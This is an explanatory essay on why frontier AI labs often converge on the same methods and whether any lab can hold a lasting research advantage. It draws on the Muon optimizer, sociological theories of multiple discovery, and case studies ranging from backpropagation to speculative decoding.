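# Why AI labs pursue the same ideas in parallel, and whether one lab can keep a research advantage

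## What counts as an idea in AI research, and what is in dispute

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run one. These companies compete hard, yet similar methods often appear at several of them within months. People who follow the industry disagree about why, and about whether one lab can keep a research advantage for long.

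Researchers at these labs mostly produce improvements to a recipe, which is the full set of choices behind a model, including its architecture, data, training methods, numerical settings and engineering. A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens.

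Researchers can express the value of an improvement as a compute factor, which is how many times more training compute a lab would need to match the result without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "compute multiplier" in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). In his example, an improvement with a multiplier of 2 cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. He estimates that common improvements have a multiplier of about 1.2, some are near 2, and an occasional one is near 10.

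### One improvement, from hunch to recipe

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's change separately, was the standard choice for years. In 2024 Keller Jordan and several collaborators proposed an alternative called Muon. They suspected that the changes to a model's weight matrices (the grids of numbers that make up most of its parameters) are too concentrated in a few directions, and that the neglected directions also matter for learning.

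Muon evens the directions out. At each step it keeps a running sum of recent gradients, the signals that show how to lower the loss. Call that matrix M. Any matrix can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ, where the entries of Σ give the strength of M in each direction. Muon sets those strengths to roughly one, which leaves O ≈ UVᵀ, and then updates the weights:

W(new) = W(old) − ηO

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. Exact factoring is slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

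Muon's early tests were small. In October 2024 it set a record in an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, with a 35% gain in speed. It was still unclear whether Muon would work for models with billions of parameters, run efficiently across a large cluster of chips, or suit the later stages of training.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) took up those questions at Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Muon's gains shrank as they moved to larger models and more text. The weights also kept growing and risked exceeding the range in which the chips' number format stays precise. The team fixed this with weight decay, an old technique from AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To test the fix, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with AdamW, plain Muon, and Muon with weight decay.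 Plain Muon learned quickly at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with the lowest loss.

Another fault lay in the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of Muon's update is √(1/max(A,B)), so large matrices moved too little and small ones too much. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by √max(A,B) to cancel this, and by 0.2 to match the usual size of AdamW's updates. With λ as the strength of the decay, the repaired rule reads:

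W(new) = W(old) − η(0.2·√max(A,B)·O + λW(old))

A lab could now switch optimizers and keep the settings it had already tuned for AdamW. Other people were working on both faults at about the same time, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, which may make the repairs small examples of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a multiple, a discovery that two or more groups make independently. (His word for a discovery that only one group makes is a singleton.)

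Muon then had to be adapted for large training runs, which spread the optimizer's working data over many chips. AdamW handles every number separately, so each chip can update its own slice, but Muon needs the whole matrix. The Moonshot team wrote a version in which each chip gathers the full matrix, computes the update, and keeps only its own part. In their scaling experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training compute, a compute factor of roughly 1.9. They published the code along with Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model they had trained with it.

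The next increase in model size caused a different problem. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes a trial run at 53 billion parameters in which the attention scores passed 1,000. These scores determine how much attention the model gives to each earlier token, and values that high usually cause sudden jumps in the loss and sometimes ruin the run. One known remedy, normalising the quantities that go into the scores, did not work with the compressed form of attention that Moonshot had chosen, so the team devised QK-Clip. This method tracks the largest score S in each attention head (one of the many parallel units that compute attention). Whenever S passes a limit τ, it shrinks the weights that produce that head's scores so that the scores are multiplied by τ/S. With τ set at 100, the full run processed 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike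 in the loss. By the estimate above, that run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The optimizer was one of many parts of the training recipe. Moonshot also had a language model rewrite good source texts in varied styles. In a test, an early version of the model scored 23.8% on a quiz of factual questions after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Moonshot also used small experiments to choose the architecture. Doubling the number of attention heads would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2% but raised the computation needed to run the model on long texts by 83%, so the team kept the smaller number.

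After this main phase, called pre-training, Moonshot applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Labs use the same technique to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kimi K2 was not a reasoning model. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Some labs also use a shortcut called distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

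Kimi K2 came about nine months after the speed contest. By mid-2026 a rival Chinese lab, DeepSeek, had also adopted Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot, and describes using Muon for most of the model. How useful a borrowed idea is depends a good deal on what the borrower has already built. DeepSeek took the general idea and the repairs that suited its own architecture, but left out QK-Clip because its attention design permits the normalisation that Moonshot's did not.

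### Four things "research advantage" can mean

The phrase covers several different assets, and Muon can illustrate each.

One kind of research advantage is knowing an idea before rivals do. If a lab had found Muon in early 2024 and kept it secret, it could have trained models with less compute than its rivals until Jordan's group published the method. This kind of advantage can end within an afternoon once the idea is public, since the core of Muon fits in a few lines of code.

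**Knowing which ideas work at scale.** By the end of 2024 anyone could read about Muon, but a reader had little reason to risk an expensive training run on it. Researchers had claimed that plenty of other optimizers beat AdamW. Such claims deserve suspicion because, as *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* shows, speed-ups shrink when researchers tune the older method properly, and the ranking of two optimizers can flip in a longer run. Moonshot knew that Muon would work at scale, and under what conditions. Some of those conditions are quite specific. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found Muon as good as AdamW or better in training runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, but one type of layer in the models it tested still did better with AdamW. A lab usually learns such things by paying for experiments, including ones that fail, and a rival who reads only about the successes will repeat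 the failures.

Two labs can both know that Muon works and still get different results from it, because labs differ in their **ability to carry out an idea**. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and vision models. With the amount of data held equal, Muon had the lower loss every time. With training time held equal, AdamW did better on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the running time. A lab with better software would have seen a different result. Chip makers now supply some of that software ready-made. NVIDIA supports Muon in its training tools and lists GLM-5, another leading open-weight model, among those trained with it. Other skills are harder to buy, such as tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without having written it down. An example is a feel for which odd-looking loss curve means trouble.

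**Having more compute.** If one lab has Muon and a rival has ten times its training compute, the rival still has more than five times as much effective compute, even at Moonshot's figure of 1.9. If the rival then adopts Muon too, the tenfold gap returns. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, argues that efficiency gains in general narrow a gap in compute only if they help the lab with less compute more. Some gains help the lab with more compute more, because their compute factor grows with scale. Muon's factor may not grow this way. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a factor of 1.55 in its own set-up, and as compute grew, loss fell at almost the same rate under Muon and the optimizer it was compared with.

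Having more compute is strictly a resource advantage, but it is hard to separate from a research advantage. According to Epoch AI, AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments and the rest on the final runs that produce released models. A lab with more chips can therefore test more ideas at realistic sizes and learn sooner which ones work. People who say a lab is ahead "in research" may mean any of these assets, and the difference matters because publishing a paper immediately gives other labs the idea but not the chips.

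### Three views of where progress comes from

One camp holds that progress is mostly shared. On this view, each new method is a short step from work the whole field has already read, so several groups will take that step. A lab soon learns what it missed from papers, released models and new employees. This shared algorithmic progress makes every lab more efficient over time, and the remaining differences between labs come from money and chips. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, took this position in *State of AI in 2026*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expects no company to have a technology that the others lack, mainly because researchers change jobs so often.

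This view would be doubtful if rivals knew that a method existed, wanted it, had the compute to look for it, and still could not match it for years. A long lead time (the period for which a lab holds a capability before a rival matches it) would not be enough by itself, because the rivals might not have wanted the capability or might have lacked the compute to pursue it.

Others credit a few exceptional people. Historians call the general version of this view the heroic theory of invention. In AI, the argument is that promising ideas are plentiful but most fail at scale, and large experiments are too expensive for any lab to test them all. The scarce resource is therefore the judgement to pick the right idea from little evidence. If only a handful of people have that judgement, the largest advances had to wait for them.

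The relevant measure is the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a result would have come if a given person or lab had not existed. If groups without a celebrated researcher kept reaching the same major results within a few months, without having heard of the earlier success, that would count heavily against the theory. So would a lab whose output held steady after its best-known scientists left. Quick imitation after an announcement would be much weaker evidence, because repeating a result is easier than being the first to believe in it.

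The last view is that the advantage belongs to the lab as a whole. A recipe contains many choices that depend on one another, as Muon, QK-Clip and the design of attention do, and a lab need not publish them. The lab also has records of failed experiments, internal software and teams used to working together. No single paper or departing employee can pass all of this on to another lab, and each new recipe builds on the previous one, so the advantage can persist and even grow. If this view is right, some companies should keep getting more from a given amount of compute than others do at the same date. This difference is called the developer effect or, less formally, "secret sauce".

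*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) sets out a way to look for a developer's advantage by splitting model performance into the parts due to scale, shared progress, the developer's own technology and the individual model. The view that a lab can keep a research advantage would be weaker if the developer's part were close to zero, if the lead in that part passed from company to company with each generation of models, or if a few people could leave a lab and rebuild its recipe elsewhere within months. A lab's place at the top of a benchmark table is weak evidence either way, because the lab could have got there by using more compute.

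The three views are more compatible than their supporters sometimes allow. The theory about exceptional people concerns where ideas begin, while the other two concern what happens to them afterwards. A few brilliant people could therefore originate most of the important methods, and every lab could still have those methods a year later. The views can also be mistaken for one another, because a company that employs several of these people will seem to have an institutional advantage, even if that advantage might disappear when they leave.

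## Why the same idea occurs to several groups at once

If AI progress is mostly shared, labs that tell each other nothing should still reach many of the same results. Sociologists had already made this argument about science and technology. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time.

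Ogburn and Thomas explained simultaneous invention by arguing that inventors combine things that already exist. Once people have boats and steam engines, someone is bound to build a steamboat. They reasoned that talented people are about as common in one century as in the next, but that the stock of things to combine keeps growing. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, Ogburn (1923) treated this growth as something like compound interest, since each invention adds to the material for later ones. On this account, the date of an invention depends mainly on when its last missing component appeared, and much less on who was around to use it.

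### Singletons as multiples cut short

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggested that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He also pointed out that this theory was itself a multiple discovery, since Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and many others had each noticed the pattern over the previous century or so and drawn much the same conclusion.

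Most discoveries have only one known finder, which seems to count against the idea that they tend to occur to several groups at once. Merton addressed this objection in 1961, in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", by arguing that single discoveries, rather than multiple ones, need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". When one group publishes, other groups that were close to the same result read the paper and drop the project, so historians later find a single discoverer.

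Merton offered several kinds of evidence for this. One was that scientists worry a great deal about being first to make a discovery. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the reasoning, they would hardly worry so much unless somebody else was likely to make the same discovery soon. Another was the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other people made them again without knowing of his work.

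Scientists' worry about priority is fairly weak evidence, since it shows only that they believe their rivals are close. Cavendish is a better case because nobody could have copied him. But his example shows only that someone else eventually made the same discoveries, and a lab that hopes to profit from a secret cares whether that takes six months or thirty years. Merton's hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because a supporter can always suppose that other groups were about to make any discovery made by only one group.

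Merton admitted a large gap in the evidence. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He therefore criticised funding bodies that wanted to eliminate "wasteful duplication", since a discovery may no longer be inevitable if only one team receives money for a hard problem.

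He also saw a role for genius. In his view, other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them to do it. This is compatible with both the shared-progress view and the view that a few exceptional people matter most, since a person who is replaceable in the long run can still save the field years.

### What the Poisson model adds

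A list of famous cases proves that different people sometimes make the same discovery independently, but not how often, because nobody compiled the list by sampling ideas at random. The economist Matt Clancy makes this objection to the whole tradition that began with Ogburn and Thomas in *How common is independent discovery?*. A hundred and fifty cases would be most of two hundred discoveries but a negligible share of a million.

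One way to approach the question is to treat discovery as partly a matter of chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pictured a thousand blindfolded men reaching at random for a thousand apples. Some apples attract several hands and others none, even though all are equally easy to reach. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of process. If an idea has on average m independent finders, the probability that exactly k groups find it is:

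P(k) = e^−m · m^k / k!

The chance that nobody finds it is therefore e^−m, and the chance that exactly one group does is m·e^−m. Historians cannot list the ideas that nobody found, so the share of multiples that they could observe, even with perfect records, is:

(1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)

| Average number of finders (m) | Ideas nobody finds | Ideas with one finder | Ideas with two or more | Multiples as a share of found ideas |
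|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | about 2.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | about 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | about 84% |

Price found that an average of about one finder per idea gave roughly the mix of pairs and triples in Merton's own collection of cases. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the model further, saw that this result was awkward for anyone who believed discoveries were inevitable. With m at 1, more than a third of the available ideas have no finder, while about two in five of the found ideas are multiples. A high share of multiples, which sounds like strong support for Ogburn and Thomas, can therefore occur even when many discoveries are never made.

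The average number of finders almost certainly varies from idea to idea, although the simple model assumes it is the same for all. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to be multiples, as Merton believed, but the number of finders had a long tail, with more cases of many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. Their measure is loose, since two papers with quite different ideas can displace the same predecessor. Still, a long tail is what we would expect if some ideas draw far more searchers than others.

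Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 ideas, 990 are ordinary, with m at 0.05, and ten are very attractive, with m at 3. Scientists will find about 48 of the ordinary ideas, and only one of those will be a multiple. They will find nine or ten of the attractive ideas, and eight will be multiples. A historian who studied only the multiples would see almost entirely attractive ideas, and might conclude that most ideas are important and that almost all important ideas are inevitable.

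### How often researchers are beaten to a result

Clancy reviews several attempts to measure directly how often researchers are beaten to a result. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of those who replied, 63% said this had happened to them at least once in their career. More usefully, 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. That is consistent with the career figure, because a researcher who completes 40 projects at that rate has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

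Surveys depend on what people notice and remember. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records for structural biology, where researchers work out proteins' three-dimensional shapes from how their crystals scatter X-rays. Researchers normally have to submit each finished structure to a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on closely related proteins without access to each other's results. They found this for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Since almost every structure goes into the database, their count also includes teams that finished second, which a historian might never hear about.

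Another group, led by Painter, tracked new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 words that later authors used, 197 (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. That share overstates independent discovery, because some authors used their own new word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2–3% is plausible here too.

Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period. Even if every decision is counted as a genuine case of simultaneous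 invention, the rate is 0.02%.

Part of the hundredfold gap between papers and patents may come from how strictly each method defines "the same idea". Two teams can study closely related proteins without producing anything that a patent examiner would treat as identical. Claims about AI labs have the same problem. "Training a model to reason with reinforcement learning" describes work at many labs, while Moonshot's QK-Clip, with its specific limit and method of shrinking weights, may describe work at only one. The level of detail someone chooses when counting multiples in AI can therefore determine the result.

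### How long an idea would wait for another finder

Simultaneous discovery is only a clue to what would have happened if the original finder had given up. Clancy uses the rates above to make a rough estimate. Suppose that the chance of someone else publishing an idea is p in any given year, and that p stays constant. The chance that the idea is still unfound after 20 years is then:

(1 − p)^20

If one team abandons an idea of average quality, the chance that no one else publishes it within 20 years is 67% when p is 2% and 54% when p is 3%. This estimate assumes that a project takes one year. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% risk is spread over both, the chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

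This is a serious problem for the strongest form of Merton's hypothesis, but the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that p is constant. An idea might become easier to find as related results accumulate, or harder as the field moves on and fewer people have a reason to look for it. Researchers can rarely observe which happens, because the people most able to repeat a discovery stop looking once they hear it has been published.

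War can make groups of scientists less likely to pursue the same ideas. After the First World War broke out, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to work from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers published on each side and found that their topics drifted further apart in every year of the war. If scientists were simply following the next inevitable step, their work should have stayed similar.

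The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for longer. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that made important advances in probability and trained Vladimir Arnold, who developed new areas of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these fields than you would expect from the size of their community. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions.

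These episodes show that capable people can go decades without pursuing an idea within their reach, though this may not be usual for the biggest ideas. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics greatly affected the American job market for mathematicians but had no clear effect on the quality of American work. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

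### Why important-looking ideas are different

Research teams crowd onto the same problems because they choose problems by expected reward. Suppose that solving a problem is worth V, that n equally capable teams are racing to solve it, and that the winner takes everything. Each team can then expect V/n. If a team could earn c by working on something else, more teams will join the race until V/n falls to c, so a problem worth ten times as much will attract about ten times as many teams. This requires teams to recognize the problem's value in advance.

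Hill and Stein found that protein structures with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. They based the predictions only on facts available before anyone started work, such as how many earlier papers discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom's survey also supports this, since scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a result.

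Clancy repeats his calculation for an important idea, assuming a 10% chance of rediscovery each year. After 20 years, only 12% of such ideas would still be undiscovered. He chose the 10% as an illustration rather than measuring it, but the direction of the effect is well supported. He concludes that independent discovery mainly protects the field from losing ideas that everyone can see are valuable. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to be lost. Few people look for them, so one researcher's decision to quit can delay their discovery for a long time.

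Even at the 10% yearly rate, the average wait for another finder is ten years, much longer than people describe in AI. For rival labs to match one another independently within months, the yearly chance would have to be far higher, so something must be leading them to the same ideas at the same time.

### What points AI labs at the same ideas

Merton's conditions were accumulated knowledge, suitable tools, and attention from enough people. AI labs meet all of them together to an unusual degree.

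Researchers at rival labs have read the same papers and often trained at the same few institutions, which can lead them to the same idea independently. For example, anyone who scaled up the Muon optimizer was likely to notice the model's weights growing, and anyone who had used AdamW already knew the remedy, weight decay. It is therefore unsurprising that people outside Moonshot were working on the same fix. Muon itself was much less obvious from the shared literature.

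Benchmarks draw every lab's attention to the same weaknesses. When the leading models all score badly on a public mathematics test, every lab can see the value of a better method. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence, described one way this influences research in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Labs have to choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams building such tasks, and he suspects that they take inspiration from the tests on which they want the next model to do well. Labs that prepare their models for the same tests will tend to develop similar training methods. Sutskever's account is partly hearsay, but the incentive he describes is clear.

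**Compute determines when labs can test an idea.** An idea can sit in the literature for years because nobody has enough compute to test it convincingly. Sutskever recalls that people in the 1990s had good ideas about neural networks but could manage only very small demonstrations, which persuaded no one. As chips become cheaper and budgets grow, several labs reach the necessary scale at around the same time. If each lab's compute triples every year, a lab with twice as much as its rival can run a given test only about seven and a half months earlier (log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years). Because both labs were waiting for the same amount of hardware, they will seem to have had the same inspiration in the same year.

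How much compute a test needs is less clear, though Sutskever argues that it is often modest. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that drew many researchers to deep learning, used two graphics chips. The original paper on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. When Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had confirmed it at larger and larger scales, Sutskever agreed. It may take little compute to discover that an idea is interesting but a great deal to justify building a flagship model on it. In that case, a small group can find an idea early, and the larger labs will still adopt it at about the same time as each other, once each has enough compute to confirm it at scale.

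Finally, **commercial pressure limits which ideas companies try**. Sutskever says that companies loved scaling pre-training because it was a low-risk way to spend money. More data and more chips would reliably produce a better model, whereas paying researchers to look for new ideas might produce nothing. As a result, he says, everyone started doing the same thing, and there are now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

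He has an interest in saying so, because his company had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and its case to investors rests on having a different technical approach. He also didn't base the remark on a count of ideas. Moonshot's reports show that labs generate many small ideas, so the remark is most believable as a claim about the few big bets that determine where a lab's compute goes.

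### Why competitors make overly similar bets

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin had reached a similar conclusion about research in general in "The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios" (1987). They argued that firms competing for the same discovery choose projects that are too similar from society's point of view, because a firm that tries something different creates a benefit it cannot keep.

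In a simplified version of the argument, two labs compete for a prize worth 100, which they split if both succeed. A standard approach has a 50% chance of working. If both labs use it, they succeed or fail together, so the chance of a discovery is 50% and each lab can expect 25.

Now suppose one lab switches to an unusual approach that has a 30% chance of working, whether or not the standard one works. The chance of at least one success rises to 65%, but the switching lab's expected winnings fall from 25 to 22.5. It has a 15% chance of winning the whole prize and a 15% chance of winning half. The other lab's expected winnings rise from 25 to 42.5, because it is less likely to have to share the prize when it succeeds. The lab therefore stays with the standard approach, even though switching would make a discovery more likely.

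In this example, a lab will switch only if the unusual approach has more than a one-in-three chance of working, even though switching would make a discovery more likely at any chance above zero. Managers at real labs have other reasons not to switch. For example, some investors forgive a failure more easily when every competitor failed in the same way.

This is compatible with Merton's defence of duplication. He was thinking of several teams working on the same hard problem, where one may succeed after the others fail. If three teams each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. Dasgupta and Maskin are concerned with teams whose chances are correlated because they rely on the same approach, and a third team adds little if it will fail for the same reason as the other two.

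When labs' choices are correlated, parallel discoveries can be common even though most ideas go unfound. Suppose ten labs each have a 10% chance of trying a certain idea, and any lab that tries it succeeds. The average number of labs that find it is one, whether or not they decide independently. If they do, there is a 65% chance that at least one lab finds the idea. If they all respond to the same signals and decide alike, that chance falls to 10%, and all ten find it whenever any of them does. Frequent parallel discoveries among AI labs would therefore be good evidence that the labs search in similar ways, but poor evidence that someone will soon find any given idea. A lab that finds an unfashionable idea could still gain a long lead.

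Competition can also lead labs to try different approaches. Sutskever told Patel that the natural response to a rival who has already taken one approach is to try another, and he expects AI companies to specialise as the market develops. In the two-lab example, one lab could expect 37.5 instead of 25 by switching to the unusual approach, if that approach were as likely to work as the standard one. Labs should therefore pursue the same approach while it is clearly the safest, and try others as its returns decline. Sutskever already sees a little of this divergence. He says pre-trained models resemble one another because companies train them on much the same data, but reinforcement learning has begun to make them differ because each company has to devise its own training.

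## Parallel discoveries in machine learning, case by case

When two groups publish the same method within months of each other, they may have worked independently, or one may have learned something from the other. To tell which happened, it helps to know when each group first disclosed its results, what earlier work both built on, whether they had any contact, and whether the later group knew that the earlier one had succeeded.

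News that a rival's idea worked, as happened with reasoning models, can be valuable even without technical details because it lets researchers drop the other ideas they were considering. Two groups can also build on the same earlier paper without knowing of each other. Their finding still counts as a multiple discovery, but the shared paper may explain why both of them made it.

None of this evidence is very strong. A group may wait a year before disclosing a result, and researchers have an incentive to describe their work as independent.

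### Backpropagation, found repeatedly over 16 years

To train a neural network, researchers need to know how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They could change each parameter in turn and run the network again, but a million parameters would require a million runs. Backpropagation finds all the answers for roughly the cost of a few runs. It starts with the error at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. If z(l) is the input to the units in layer l, f is the function that each unit applies, and W(l+1) holds the weights leading to the next layer, the error signal δ for layer l is:

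δ(l) = [W(l+1)ᵀ δ(l+1)] ⊙ f′(z(l))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. The saving comes from each layer reusing the signal from the layer after it.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure behind backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a way to study rounding errors in computer programs. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 Harvard thesis and published an application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, LeCun's in French. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that made the method famous. They credited Parker with deriving a similar rule independently.

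There is a good case that the discoveries were independent, mainly because communication between researchers was so poor. Few neural-network researchers would have seen a Finnish thesis on rounding errors. But the same history suggests that a missed idea may not be rediscovered soon. The mathematics was available throughout, but few people worked on neural networks and computers were too slow to make the method look impressive. Attention from enough people was probably the only one of Merton's conditions that was missing.

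### New combinations of familiar parts

Two groups independently developed variational autoencoders within about a month of each other. These systems learn to generate data such as images. An encoder network turns an image into a probability distribution over short numerical codes, and a decoder network turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. The random draw complicates training because backpropagation cannot pass through it directly.

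In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted a solution in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). They wrote the random code z as:

z = μ + σε

The encoder supplies the average μ and the spread σ, while ε is noise that does not depend on the parameters, so training can adjust μ and σ in the usual way. The next month, *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) presented rules for passing gradients through random variables. The DeepMind team also trained a "recognition model" that did the encoder's job.

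A month is very little time to copy a method like this, test it and write it up. The two teams did share a literature, and Kingma and Welling cited an October 2013 paper co-written by Daan Wierstra of the DeepMind team. Credit has since become less even. ICLR (2024), one of the field's main conferences, gave its first Test of Time award to Kingma and Welling's paper. The award is weak evidence of who was first, because the organisers considered only papers from their own conference and the DeepMind paper had appeared at another. But prizes like this can lead later readers to think that only one team made the discovery.

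The image-captioning systems of late 2014 are machine learning's closest parallel to the steamboat in Ogburn and Thomas's theory. Groups at Google, Stanford, the University of Toronto, and Baidu with UCLA each published a system that joined an image-recognition network to a language network, which wrote a caption for a photograph word by word. Google's version gave the image to the language network only at the start. The Baidu–UCLA version used the image at every word, and Stanford's researchers first matched phrases to parts of the picture.

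Trained image networks and public collections of captioned photographs had only recently become available, and other groups had just shown that neural networks could translate whole sentences. Anyone who knew the translation work could adapt it to write captions by giving the network a picture instead of a foreign sentence.

These discoveries were probably less simultaneous than the dates suggest. The Baidu–UCLA paper came out in October, and several others followed in mid-November, around the submission deadline for a large computer-vision conference. A shared deadline brings papers out together even when their authors had the idea months apart. The groups were also not very isolated from one another, since they belonged to a small community and shared many teachers and references.

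### Speculative decoding in detail

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's parameters from memory. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024) explain in *Looking back at speculative decoding* that this leaves hardware idle, because AI chips can usually perform hundreds of operations for every byte they read, but a transformer generating text performs only a few. A chip could therefore check several tokens in about the time it needs to produce one.

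In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model scores all the guesses in one pass. The method then checks the guesses in order, keeping each one until one fails a random test. It replaces that token, discards any guesses after it, and starts again. This saves time because even a small model can predict much of a text.

The test has to leave the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If the large model gives token x a probability of p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the method accepts a drafted x with probability:

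min(1, p(x)/q(x))

If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution:

p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

The sum runs over every possible token y. Suppose that a sentence about a film director could continue with "Steven" or "Quentin". The large model gives them 70% and 30%, but the draft model gives them 90% and 10%. The draft model therefore guesses "Steven" in 90% of cases. The method keeps seven-ninths of those guesses, so "Steven" survives in 70% of all cases. In the remaining 20%, the method rejects "Steven" and replaces it with "Quentin", the only word that the draft model underrated. The draft model also guesses "Quentin" in 10% of cases, and the method keeps all of those guesses, which brings that word's total to 30% and makes the final probabilities exactly the same as the large model's.

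The same calculation works for any pair of models. Accepted guesses produce token x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements produce it with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These add up to p(x), so a poor draft model can waste time but cannot change the probabilities.

How much time the method saves depends on three quantities. Let α be the average chance of accepting a guess, γ the number of guesses per round, and c the time for one step of the draft model as a fraction of one step of the large model. If acceptances are independent, the expected speed-up is:

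(1 − α^(γ+1)) / [(1 − α)(γc + 1)]

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), from Google Research, derived this formula and tested it on an 11-billion-parameter model that translated English into German. With a draft model of 77 million parameters, α was 0.75, γ was 7 and c was 0.02. The formula predicted a speed-up of 3.2, and the team measured 3.4. A draft model ten times larger was more accurate, with α at 0.82, but it was so much slower that the speed-up fell to 1.7.

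Their paper appeared in November 2022. In February 2023, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the same acceptance rule and correction in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. In their tests, the method made Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, 1.9 to 2.5 times faster. Much of their engineering differed from the earlier paper's. Chinchilla ran on 16 chips, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter draft model would have spent too long passing data between them, so the team trained a wide 4-billion-parameter draft model with only eight layers. It took 1.8 milliseconds per token, compared with Chinchilla's 14.1.

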